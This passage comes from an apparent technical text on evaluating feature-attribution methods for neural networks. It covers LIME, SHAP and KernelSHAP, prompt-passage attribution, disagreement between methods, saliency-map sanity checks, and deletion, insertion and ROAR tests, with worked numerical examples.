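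Another experiment did compare a better classifier with a worse one, both of which sorted messages from online discussion groups into Christianity and atheism. Ribeiro and colleagues trained one on the raw messages and the other after removing many words that wouldn't generalise. On the original test set, the first scored 94.0 per cent and the second 88.6. On web pages collected separately, the first scored 57.3 per cent and the second 69.0. The researchers showed explanations from both classifiers to people without expertise in machine learning, with 100 people for each way of producing and choosing the explanations, and asked which classifier would do better in the real world. People generally chose the second, although it had scored lower on the original test set. A simpler procedure that removed the most influential words one after another also helped them choose, but LIME helped more.

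### Shapley values and SHAP

Deng and colleagues express occlusion and Shapley values with one formula, a weighted sum of the changes in output when a feature joins different sets of other features. Occlusion puts all the weight on the set that contains every other feature. Shapley values spread the weight over all possible sets. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made them the basis of SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations. The score of feature i is

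φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of features, v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present, and the sum runs over every set S that excludes i. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i when features are added in a random order.

For the two-input function, v is 0 with neither input, 1 with x1 alone, 0.5 with x2 alone and 1 with both. Every fraction is ½, so x1 scores ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.75 and x2 scores ½(0.5 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25.

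Integrated gradients gave 2/3 and 1/3 because it raises both inputs together and uses the outputs along the way, whereas Shapley values depend only on these four outputs.

LIME's scores for an unlimited width were also 0.75 and 0.25, but the two methods generally differ when there are more than two inputs.

Lundberg and Lee prove that, once v is fixed, Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties:

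- **Local accuracy.** The scores add up to the output minus the output with no features present, as completeness requires.
- **Missingness.** A feature that is absent from the input gets a score of zero.
- **Consistency.** If a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every set of other features, its score doesn't fall.

The theorem doesn't determine v, so two people who define a missing feature differently can satisfy all three properties and still get different scores.

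Lundberg and Lee also compared the scores with people's judgements. In one story, three men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, and the group won $1 for each question its best member got right. Occlusion would give the first man $1 and the others nothing, because the group would have won $4 without him and $5 without either of the others. Shapley values give the men $3, $2 and $0. The 52 people who divided the money agreed with SHAP much more than with LIME or DeepLIFT, the other methods tested. This result supports the plausibility of Shapley values, but a fair division of winnings need not describe how a network computes its output.

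### Estimating the scores

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's output for all 2ⁿ sets of n features, which is 1,048,576 sets for 20 features and more than a billion for 30. One shortcut is to add the features one at a time in random orders, then average the change in output from adding each feature. With 20 features, 100 orders take about 2,000 runs of the model.

Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP instead fits a linear model to masked copies, much as LIME does. It leaves out LIME's penalty and gives a copy with k of the n features present the weight

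(n − 1) / [C(n, k) × k × (n − k)]

where C(n, k) is the number of sets of size k. With four features, the weight is 0.25 for copies with one or three features present and 0.125 for copies with two. It is infinite for the empty and full sets, which forces the scores to add up correctly. If the fit includes every set, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values, and a sample of sets gives an estimate. Lundberg and Lee found that this took fewer runs than sampling orders for similar accuracy. Unlike LIME, KernelSHAP gives a copy with nearly everything removed as much weight as one with nearly everything intact, so its scores don't describe a neighbourhood of the input.

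Even the shortcut can take a lot of computation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) used 1,500 sampled sets and 40 rows of replacement values to explain a model with only 12 features. Each explanation required about 60,000 model outputs and took roughly 2.5 seconds. Other shortcuts use the structure of the model. For a linear model with independent features, each feature's score is its weight times the difference between its value and its average.

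### What stands in for a missing feature

A network that expects twenty inputs can't run on twelve, so the missing values have to be replaced. Independent replacement draws them from the data while ignoring the features that are present, whereas conditional replacement draws them only from cases that match those features. Sarpong and Commey note that the two methods agree only if the features are independent of one another. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with conditional averages but often assume independence to compute it, so the values software reports may not match the definition.

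An invented example shows how each can mislead. Two thermometers in a greenhouse always agree. Both read 1 on warm days and 0 on cool days, which are equally common. Network A outputs the first reading, and the second has no effect. Network B gives the same outputs as A whenever the thermometers agree. Its training data included no disagreements, and it happens to output 11 when only the first thermometer reads 1, and 0 when only the second does. On a warm day both networks output 1, which is 0.5 above their average.

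| Network | Replacement | First thermometer | Second thermometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Independent | 0.5 | 0 |
| A | Conditional | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B | Independent | 3 | −2.5 |
| B | Conditional | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Conditional replacement gives half the credit in network A to a thermometer that has no effect, because its reading reveals the other thermometer's reading. Independent replacement scores network A correctly, but its scores for network B come mostly from a combination of inputs that never occurs. Patel cites earlier work that describes this as a choice between being true to the model and being true to the data, with neither right for every purpose.

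For the leaf network, independent replacement works better. The mark and the signs of disease always appeared together in the cooperative's pictures, so conditional replacement would give credit to brown spots that the network doesn't use. Conditional averages are also hard to estimate for photographs, because hardly any two pictures match in the parts that remain.

People can also build models that make explanations of this kind look harmless when the models are not.

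### Removing passages from a prompt

For a language model that answers from supplied documents, the natural features are the passages in the prompt. ContextCite (Cohen-Wang et al., 2024) deletes random selections of sentences from the documents and measures how probable the model's original answer is under each shortened prompt. It converts each probability p to log(p/(1 − p)), so that effects can add up without running into 0 or 1, and then fits a sparse linear model to the converted values. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that as few as 32 shortened prompts could be enough, even for documents with hundreds of sentences, because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences.

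Random deletion handles repetition better than occlusion does. If two sentences state the same fact and either is enough for the answer, occlusion deletes them one at a time and gives both a score of zero. If the output is 1 when at least one sentence is present and 0 when both are deleted, a linear fit to all four combinations gives each a score of 0.5.

A high score means that a sentence made the answer more likely, but the sentence may not support the answer, because the model may have misread it. If every sentence scores close to zero, the model may have been able to answer from what it learned in training.

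Newer methods need less computation or drop the assumption that the effects of removing inputs add up. AttriBoT, by Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), speeds up deletion of one passage at a time by reusing earlier calculations, testing large blocks of text before their parts, and using a smaller model in place of the large one. They report a speed-up of more than 300 times. SPEX, by Kang and colleagues (2025), searches prompts of up to about a thousand parts for groups of inputs that matter only in combination. Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025) used measured deletion effects to train a predictor that estimates these effects from a model's attention weights. After training, it needs no new deletions for each answer.

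### How often methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists cared less about the exact numbers than about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction.

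The researchers then measured disagreement among six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. One measure, feature agreement, is the share of top features that two explanations have in common. A stricter one, rank agreement, counts only the features in the same position in both. If one method ranks age, income and sex in that order and another ranks income, age and sex, feature agreement is 1 but rank agreement is 1/3.

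On news texts, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. That is low, but random ordering of a text of average length would give only about 0.02, and the measure counts a word ranked third by one method and fourth by another as a complete mismatch. Feature agreement, by contrast, can make methods look too similar. Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of seven features in records of criminal defendants, where two random choices of five would already agree on 71 per cent on average.

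For images, agreement between methods depended on which methods were compared and on whether they scored segments or single pixels. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which both scored segments, and 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which both scored pixels.

Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. On the defendants' records, the plain gradient agreed consistently with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. The first pair measures sensitivity and the second measures contribution, so both can be right. Sarpong and Commey argue more generally that asking which of two explanations is correct is usually the wrong question, because methods rest on different assumptions. Two runs of LIME with the same settings share the same assumptions,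 so disagreement between them is sampling error.

In a follow-up study, Krishna and colleagues showed about 25 researchers and engineers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

Later studies separate some of the causes. Patel repeatedly explained a fixed model's income predictions for 120 people, and LIME's scores were 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent across repeats than KernelSHAP's. Patel then rounded each person's age to the middle of a range. Depending on the rounding, 45 to 94 per cent of people got a markedly different SHAP score for age without changing predicted class. The ranking of the features barely changed, which is reassuring for practitioners who look mainly at rankings.

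*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) instead keeps SHAP fixed and compares different models that make the same predictions. The greenhouse example shows why their explanations can differ. If one network depends only on the first thermometer and another only on the second, they always give the same output, but independent replacement correctly gives them opposite scores.

Another response is to train models so that explanation methods agree about them, which *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats as a setting that developers can adjust. But methods can agree and still be wrong. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, trained a small network to detect positive or negative sentiment from 116 internal features of the language model GPT-2 Small. Correlations between the feature rankings from SHAP,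 integrated gradients and gradient times input ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. The researchers then strengthened each feature inside GPT-2 and measured how the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed. The methods' scores had a correlation of at most 0.28 with the size of these changes and didn't reliably predict their direction. Part of the mismatch may arise because the scores explained the small network, while the interventions measured GPT-2 itself.

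## Testing whether a map depends on what the network learned

Nobody knows the correct attribution for a photograph, but a weaker requirement is easy to test. A map that explains what a network learned should change when that learning is destroyed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests based on this idea, and some popular methods failed them.

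### Randomising weights and shuffling labels

The weight test replaces trained weights with random ones. The cascading version starts at the layer that computes the logits and works down towards the pixels, producing a new map at each step until the whole network is random. Another version randomises one layer and keeps the trained weights in the others, which shows how much the map depends on that layer.

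In the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it got more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels right, which it could do only by memorising them. They then compared this network's maps with those of a network trained on the true labels, using the same test images for both.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomised the weights of Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier, in 17 steps. It also used two smaller networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, trained on MNIST and on Fashion MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing. The label test used only the smaller networks.

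The similarity of two maps was measured in three ways. Rank correlation compares the order in which the maps rank the pixels, using either signed or absolute values. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the averages, variances and covariance of small patches, and equals 1 for identical maps. The third measure correlates histograms of gradients, which summarise the directions of edges in each part of a map. Real maps compared with random noise scored within 0.005 of zero on every measure.

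| Method | After randomising the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changed substantially | Changed substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changed | Changed, with more disconnected patches |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Kept the object's outline but lost the signs | Kept the outline, with different signs |
| Guided backpropagation | No change reported | Changed, but still highlighted most of the digit |

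Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, also appeared to stay the same when the weights were random. These results overstated how little the maps change, because a bug in the code had kept both guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical even after the early layers were randomised, as *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) confirmed. In that paper's maps, guided backpropagation still gave the same picture when only the last layer was random, which is a serious problem because the last layer determines which class wins.

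Adebayo and colleagues found that the failing maps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a standard tool that marks sharp changes in a picture without using a network. An edge detector would outline the leaf, its spots and the photographer's mark regardless of what the leaf network had learned.

Even the plain gradient can act like an edge detector in a very simple network. Suppose a network slides one 3-by-3 filter over a grey image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient for a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby ReLU units are active. In a uniform region all nine are in the same state, so the gradient is the same throughout the region. At an edge the pattern differs, so the edge shows up on the map.

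### Why multiplying by the input keeps the outline

Gradient times input keeps the object's outline because the input already contains it. Suppose 80 per cent of an image's pixels are black, with the value 0, and the rest are white. We multiply the image by two unrelated sets of random gradients. Both maps are zero on every black pixel and almost never zero on a white one. If we take absolute values, the rank correlation between the maps is about 0.98. If we keep the signs, it is about 0, because each white pixel is equally likely to be positive or negative in either map.

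Inception v3 showed the same pattern. The signed rank correlation for integrated gradients fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but a viewer could still make out the bird in the map after several more steps of randomisation.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, tested this explanation by using integrated gradients without multiplying the average gradient by the input's distance from the baseline. Without this multiplication, maps from an Inception network looked random from the third randomised layer onwards, and their structural similarity to the original map was about half that of the full method. The multiplication mattered much less for text. In BERT, a language model they had trained to classify sentiment, the scores after randomisation were dissimilar to the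 original scores with or without it. A word's score sums many numbers across its embedding, and the positive and negative terms largely cancel, so there is no outline to preserve.

The treatment of signs had already caused a dispute. An earlier paper by Adebayo and colleagues, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), had reported that random and trained networks gave similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly replied in *A Note about* (2018), printing the total of the integrated gradients scores under each map as they randomised the network. By completeness, this total equals the logit minus its value at the baseline, so it must change when that difference does. The later paper reports signed correlations too, but it scales every map to the same range, which removes the total. Adebayo and colleagues argue that viewers usually can't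 see the total in a map. Both sides have a point, because the scores depend on the weights but a picture of their absolute values may hardly change when the weights do.

### Why guided backpropagation restores the picture

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved that guided backpropagation can approximately reproduce its input even in an untrained network. Their simplest case has one convolutional layer with many random filters, followed directly by the logits. For a single patch of the image, the argument runs as follows:

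1. A filter activates its ReLU unit only if the product of its weights and the patch is positive.
2. Guided backpropagation sends back the weights of active filters, but only those with a positive connection to the chosen logit.
3. Each of these filters has a part that points along the patch and a part at right angles to it. The parts along the patch add up, while the parts at right angles are random and cancel.
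4. What remains is roughly the patch itself, and all the patches together make up roughly the whole picture, whichever logit was chosen.

The plain gradient also uses only active filters, but their connections to the logit have both signs, so the parts along the patch cancel too and the map is noise. Deconvolution also gives noise here, because it includes inactive filters. If a max-pooling layer is added, deconvolution restores the picture as well, because the positions the layer records mostly belong to active filters.

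The cancelling works well because patches are small. A 3-by-3 colour patch has only 27 numbers, whereas each hidden unit in a fully connected network takes in the whole picture. Guided backpropagation produced noise with 4,096 such units. Even 70,000 units on a picture reduced to 64 by 64 pixels didn't match a convolutional layer with 64 filters.

Training makes the recovery partial because trained filters respond to particular patterns, such as edges, so featureless patches drop out of the map. Nie and colleagues loaded trained weights into the lower layers of VGG-16 and left the upper ones random. Once the trained weights reached the last group of convolutional layers, the map looked almost the same as the fully trained network's. So guided backpropagation depends on training, but mainly through filtering that all classes share. This also explains why its maps for the cat and the dog in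 one photograph were nearly identical.

### Why some relevance maps don't depend on the last layers

Relevance propagation fails in the same way, but Sixt and colleagues found a different cause. Under the positive-terms rule, no share of relevance is negative, so each layer mixes the relevance it receives without subtracting.

Suppose every layer has two units, and each unit passes 60 per cent of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 40 per cent to the other unit in the layer below. An explanation of "cat" starts with all the relevance on the first unit, and an explanation of "dog" starts with all of it on the second.

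| Layers passed | Relevance for "cat" | Relevance for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.50016, 0.49984 | 0.49984, 0.50016 |

The difference shrinks fivefold at every layer, and after five layers the two explanations are practically the same. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, a long chain of such steps sends every starting point in the same direction. The last layers can then affect only the overall strength of the map, and scaling the map for display removes this effect.

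Negative shares can prevent this convergence. If each unit passed on 1.5 and −0.5 of its relevance, the difference would double at every layer. But the common alpha-beta rule with α = 2 uses negative shares and still converged in the experiments. DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative contributions affect each other, was the only modified rule that passed. The basic relevance rule also passed, because in ReLU networks it amounts to gradient times input.

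Sixt and colleagues also compared the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class on 200 ImageNet pictures. The structural similarity between the two maps was very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. The researchers suggest that the problem went unnoticed partly because benchmark pictures usually show one object, so a map that ignores the class still highlights that object.

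Combining rules helps only partly. With the basic rule in the fully connected layers and an alpha-beta rule in the convolutional ones, a combination similar to that in the tissue-image study, VGG-16's maps did change when its weights were randomised. But mostly the brightness of whole regions changed, while the fine detail stayed. Users therefore have more reason to trust which regions of such a map are bright than the detail within them.

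### Whether the tests are fair

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object that the result depends on the task. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so the correct map for a trained network highlights the digit. An untrained network may respond to the digit for the same reason, and the two maps are then similar even if the method is perfectly faithful.

They designed tasks where the two maps should differ. In one, they joined a picture from one group of ImageNet classes (such as an espresso) to a picture from another group (such as a baboon), and the label depended only on the first group. They trained a network on these pairs to about 77 per cent accuracy. Its guided backpropagation map highlighted only the espresso, while maps from a random network and from a network not trained on this task highlighted both halves. The plain gradient showed the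 same pattern, so both methods passed.

This evidence consists of example maps rather than measurements, but it refutes the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the network. It is compatible with the theory of Nie and colleagues, because training on the pairs could have taught the convolutional layers to filter out baboons, and guided backpropagation would reflect that. Guided backpropagation would still be a poor way to find out why a network preferred "cat" to "dog" in a picture of both.

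Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, question the procedure because randomising the top of a network can leave much of its behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no set of weights above them can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should leave the grass dark before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. If one of two equally large groups of units has activations ten times as high as the other's, and its total contribution through random weights is positive, the weaker group's contribution exceeds it only about 3 per cent of the time.

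Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer near the top of ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits remained clearly correlated with their original values. Because the network had not changed completely, a map that did would have misrepresented it.

The similarity measure also favours methods with noisy maps, such as the plain gradient, regardless of how faithful the maps are. Pure noise gets nearly the best possible score because it shares no structure with the original map. Binder and colleagues found that guided backpropagation and several relevance rules did worse than gradients on the randomisation test but were substantially better at finding regions that lowered the output when blurred.

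### What a pass and a failure show

A method that fails the test can't distinguish the two networks being compared. That counts against the method only if the networks treat the picture differently, which their logits can help to establish. A method that fails for one purpose may still be useful for another. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that maps from modified backward passes represent the input information a network uses, rather than a score for each input. It notes that such maps have helped people find spurious correlations.

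A pass shows only that the weights affect the map in some way. A program that used the weights to seed random noise would pass and explain nothing. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) therefore claims too much when it takes low similarity after randomisation as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". Binder and colleagues would use the test only to decide whether randomisation has an effect, not to rank methods that pass. *LightX3ECG* (2022), a paper on heart recordings, compares methods that pass. With the last layer randomised, it reports rank correlations of 0.10 and 0.11 on two datasets for its version of Grad-CAM, against 0.16 and 0.18 for SHAP. The lower correlations may reflect noise rather than a better explanation.

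Several revised tests avoid some of these problems:

- Yona and Greenfeld's tasks include objects that a trained network should ignore, so the correct map is roughly known in advance.
- Sixt and colleagues keep the network fixed, start two random sets of relevance scores at the same upper layer, and measure whether they end up pointing in the same direction lower down.
- Binder and colleagues suggest excluding pixels to which the lower layers don't respond, and removing whatever part of the explanation passes through skip connections. They admit that this has to be worked out for each architecture.

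The original test is still a simple control for the fruit growers' cooperative, which could map one picture with the trained leaf network and again with a randomised copy. If the corner is bright in both maps, its brightness may come from the sharp edges of the mark rather than from anything the network learned. If the corner is bright only in the trained network's map, training made the difference, and the corner is worth testing directly.

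### Shifting every input by a constant

A map can also be unreliable because it changes when the network's behaviour doesn't. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, added a constant to all the input data in a way that had no effect on the model. Many methods still gave different attributions. The paper proposed that every method should respond to such transformations only as much as the model does, a requirement it called input invariance.

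The network for min(1, x1 + x2) shows how this happens. Its hidden unit computes ReLU(1 − x1 − x2). If we add 1 to both inputs and raise the unit's bias from 1 to 3, the two changes cancel, so every output stays the same. The point (0.2, 0.3) becomes (1.2, 1.3), and the output is 0.5 in both cases.

| Method | Scores before the shift | Scores after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
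| Gradient times input | 0.2, 0.3 | 1.2, 1.3 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 0.2, 0.3 | 1.2, 1.3 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline moved to (1, 1) | – | 0.2, 0.3 |

Integrated gradients gives the same map after the inputs are shifted if the baseline is shifted by the same amount. The error is to keep 0 as the baseline when 0 no longer represents the same colour. This can easily happen, since some programs store black as 0 and others subtract the average colour first, which makes 0 the average colour. Gradient times input has no baseline to adjust, so when the average has been subtracted, it compares the picture with the average colour, whether or not the user intended that.

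### Small changes that alter the map

In 2017 Ghorbani, Abid and Zou searched for changes to a picture that were too small to notice but would substantially alter the map without changing the predicted class. They found such changes for several methods, including plain gradients and integrated gradients.

Curvature explains how this is possible. If a small change δ turns the input x into x + δ, the gradient becomes approximately

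∇f(x + δ) ≈ ∇f(x) + Hδ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the pixels. If H is large, a tiny δ can change the gradient a great deal while hardly affecting the output. Take f(x) = x + 0.001 sin(1000x), a straight line with a very fine ripple. At x = 0 its slope is 2, and at x = 0.00314 its slope is 0, although the output has risen by only 0.00314. A ReLU network has no curvature between its creases, but its gradient jumps at every crease, and many creases close together have a similar effect.

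Kokhlikyan and colleagues cite 2019 work by Dombrowski and colleagues, who made maps harder to manipulate by replacing each ReLU with softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), a smooth function that rounds off ReLU's sharp corner. Kokhlikyan and colleagues found in their own tests that this replacement also made the scores better at predicting how the output responds to small input changes. But the smoothed network is a slightly different function, so its maps explain the original network only to the extent that the two behave alike.

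Whether an unstable map is wrong depends on what it is supposed to measure. In the example, both slopes are correct, so the gradient accurately reflects an unstable function. But someone who wants to know how the output responds to a visible change in x needs an answer of about 1, which they could get by averaging over a wider range, as SmoothGrad does. Sarpong and Commey similarly view attribution failures in general as the result of using a method to answer a question it wasn't designed for. LIME's variation between runs is different because it comes from sampling, not from the network.

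Stability alone is weak evidence of faithfulness, since an edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, would also be stable. Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured how far integrated gradients scores for BERT could move under small changes to the input. The value was 0.33 for the trained network and between 0.27 and 0.34 as they randomised its layers, so the scores were about as stable without the training as with it.

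A map can mislead by staying the same when the network's decision changes. Nie and colleagues made a tiny change to a picture of a panda, which caused VGG-16 to classify it as a busby, a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

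## Testing whether a map marks the inputs the network uses

A saliency map can depend on the trained weights and still highlight pixels that have little effect on the output. A more direct test is to remove the highlighted pixels and see how the output changes.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Samek and colleagues scored maps this way in 2016. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed two versions, deletion and insertion, that later papers adopted. Deletion sets pixels to a constant value, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and records the class probability after each step. A good map should give a small area under the curve of probability against the fraction of pixels removed. Insertion starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a good map should give a large area.

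The function min(1, x1 + x2) at (1, 0.5) is small enough to work out by hand, with 0 as the value of a removed input:

| Order | Outputs during deletion | Area | Outputs during insertion | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1, then x2 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.75 |
| x2, then x1 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.5 |

A map does better on both measures if it ranks x1 first. Integrated gradients (0.67 and 0.33), Shapley values (0.75 and 0.25) and occlusion (0.5 and 0) all rank it first, so they get identical areas, because the curves depend on the order of the scores but not their sizes.

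Petsiuk and colleagues used the curves to test their own method, also called RISE. It runs the network on thousands of randomly masked copies of a picture and averages the masks, giving more weight to masks that left the class probable. For a ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet, the average areas were:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |
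| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| Occlusion with a sliding square | 0.142 | 0.662 |

RISE's lead is unsurprising because it scores pixels by how the network responds to partly masked images, which is close to what the curves measure.

The two measures can also rank methods differently. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharp maps score better on deletion and spread-out maps score better on insertion. It argues for deletion because that test starts from the original picture, while insertion starts far from it. The paper's own method scores best on deletion, but the argument is reasonable, at least for the first few steps.

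Later in the deletion curve, the network receives half-erased pictures unlike anything in its training data, so its output may fall because the missing pixels mattered or because the picture is unfamiliar. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier may label an oval region on a plain background a balloon, so they start insertion from a blurred copy. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) describes a case where hiding about 4 per cent of the pixels, in RISE's order, changed the predicted class. To attribute the change to those pixels, we would need to know what happens when patches of the same size and shape cover other parts of the picture.

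### Removing pixels and retraining

Altering pictures can greatly reduce a network's accuracy because the altered pictures are unlike those it was trained on. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on unaltered pictures fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent. But a new ResNet-50 trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53 per cent, so most of the information needed to classify the pictures was still there.

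They therefore proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Score the pixels of every training and test picture with the method being tested.
2. Replace the highest-scoring 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of pixels in each picture with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training pictures and measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures.
4. Compare the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing random pixels.

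A larger loss counts as a better result for the method. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each combination of method, dataset and removal level. Besides ImageNet, they used Birdsnap, a collection of bird photographs, and Food-101, which has pictures of dishes. The table gives the new networks' accuracy after the removal of 90 per cent of the pixels:

| Ranking of the pixels | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
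|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 66.65% | 84.54% |
| Random | 38.12% | 68.37% |
| Edge detector | 44.33% | 69.58% |
| Gradient | 56.08% | 78.36% |
| Integrated gradients | 60.30% | 80.87% |
| Guided backpropagation | 59.76% | 75.69% |
| SmoothGrad | 65.02% | 83.14% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.40% | 8.34% |
| VarGrad | 9.23% | 15.69% |

The methods in the last three rows all start from plain gradients of noisy copies of the input. SmoothGrad averages them, SmoothGrad-Squared squares them before averaging, and VarGrad takes their variance. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad clearly beat the random ranking. The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than random at nearly every removal level on all three datasets, although guided backpropagation did slightly better than random at 10 per cent.

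Part of this failure comes from the signs of the scores. Hooker and colleagues ranked signed scores, so they removed the pixels with the most negative scores last, although these can be informative too. On Birdsnap, a new network classified 62.64 per cent of pictures correctly from only the tenth of pixels that integrated gradients scored highest, and 60.30 per cent from only the tenth it scored lowest. With a random tenth, it got about 38 per cent. When they squared the scores before ranking, all three basic methods did slightly better than random, which is still weak but less damning than the results in the table.

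Integrated gradients also did poorly in smaller tests on CIFAR-10. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), accuracy didn't drop with either integrated gradients or guided backpropagation until 70 per cent of the pixels were removed. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) notes that satisfying axioms such as completeness did not help integrated gradients in this test. Grad-CAM was among the best methods in both papers.

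### Which network the result describes

ROAR measures the accuracy of a new network, while the map explains the original one. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't drop, either those pixels didn't matter or other pixels contain the same information.

For the leaf network, a faithful map gives its highest scores to the photographer's mark, so ROAR removes the mark from every picture of a diseased leaf. The new network learns to recognise brown spots instead and classifies the test pictures correctly. Because accuracy hasn't dropped, the map appears to have failed, even though it correctly identified what the original network used.

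The same problem appears in the artificial data that Hooker and colleagues used to validate ROAR. Each example had 16 features that shared a strong source of noise, and only four of them were related to the label. The researchers fitted a linear model and removed the 12 uninformative features first, the worst possible ranking. Accuracy fell quickly when they did not retrain the model, but when they did, it held steady until they began removing the informative features. They took the result with retraining as the correct one.

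But the original model did use the uninformative features. Because they contain the shared noise, a least-squares fit gives them weights that help cancel that noise in the other four features. Removing them without retraining leaves the noise uncancelled, so the fall in accuracy correctly showed that the original model used them. ROAR, which retrains the model, correctly showed that the remaining features were enough to predict the label. ROAR is therefore a better test of which features in a dataset carry information about the label than of how a particular network uses them.

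### Masks that reveal the class, and maps that gain from blurring

Retraining also gives the new network something to learn from that was not in the original pictures, namely the shape of the removed area. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, describe a task where the class is "left" or "right", depending on where an object appears. A good map marks the object, and ROAR replaces it with a flat patch. The new network can then read the class from the position of the patch. They separate this effect with an identity from information theory:

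I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

Here C is the class, M is the mask of removed pixels and x′ is the altered picture. The left side is the information x′ contains about the class, which limits how accurate a new network can be. The terms on the right are the information about the class in the remaining pixels once the mask is known, the information in the mask, and the information the mask would add once x′ is known. If the two positions are equally likely and the background is uninformative, the first term is 0 and the second is 1 bit. The third is 0 because the flat patch already shows where the mask is. The total is 1 bit, which is enough for perfect accuracy even though the object has been removed.

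Their alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), hides the mask by filling in each removed pixel from its neighbours and adding a little noise. The filled-in pictures are also less strange, so ROAD can test the original network without retraining, using about 1 per cent of the computation. Rong and colleagues report that it ranks methods more consistently. Under the older procedure, the ranking of integrated gradients and its variants depended on whether the most or the least important pixels were removed first.

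*F-Fidelity* (2024) instead fine-tunes the network so that inputs with missing parts are less unfamiliar to it. This changes the network less than training a new one from scratch, but the network tested is still not exactly the one that someone wanted to explain.

The shape of a map affects its score in both ROAR and ROAD. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of removing random pixels from CUB-200, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. A retrained network got 71.0 per cent of pictures right when they removed half the pixels at scattered positions, but 28.2 per cent when they removed a single random rectangle of the same area. Neither method used any information about a network. Scattered pixels have neighbours with nearly the same colour, while a rectangle can cover a whole bird.

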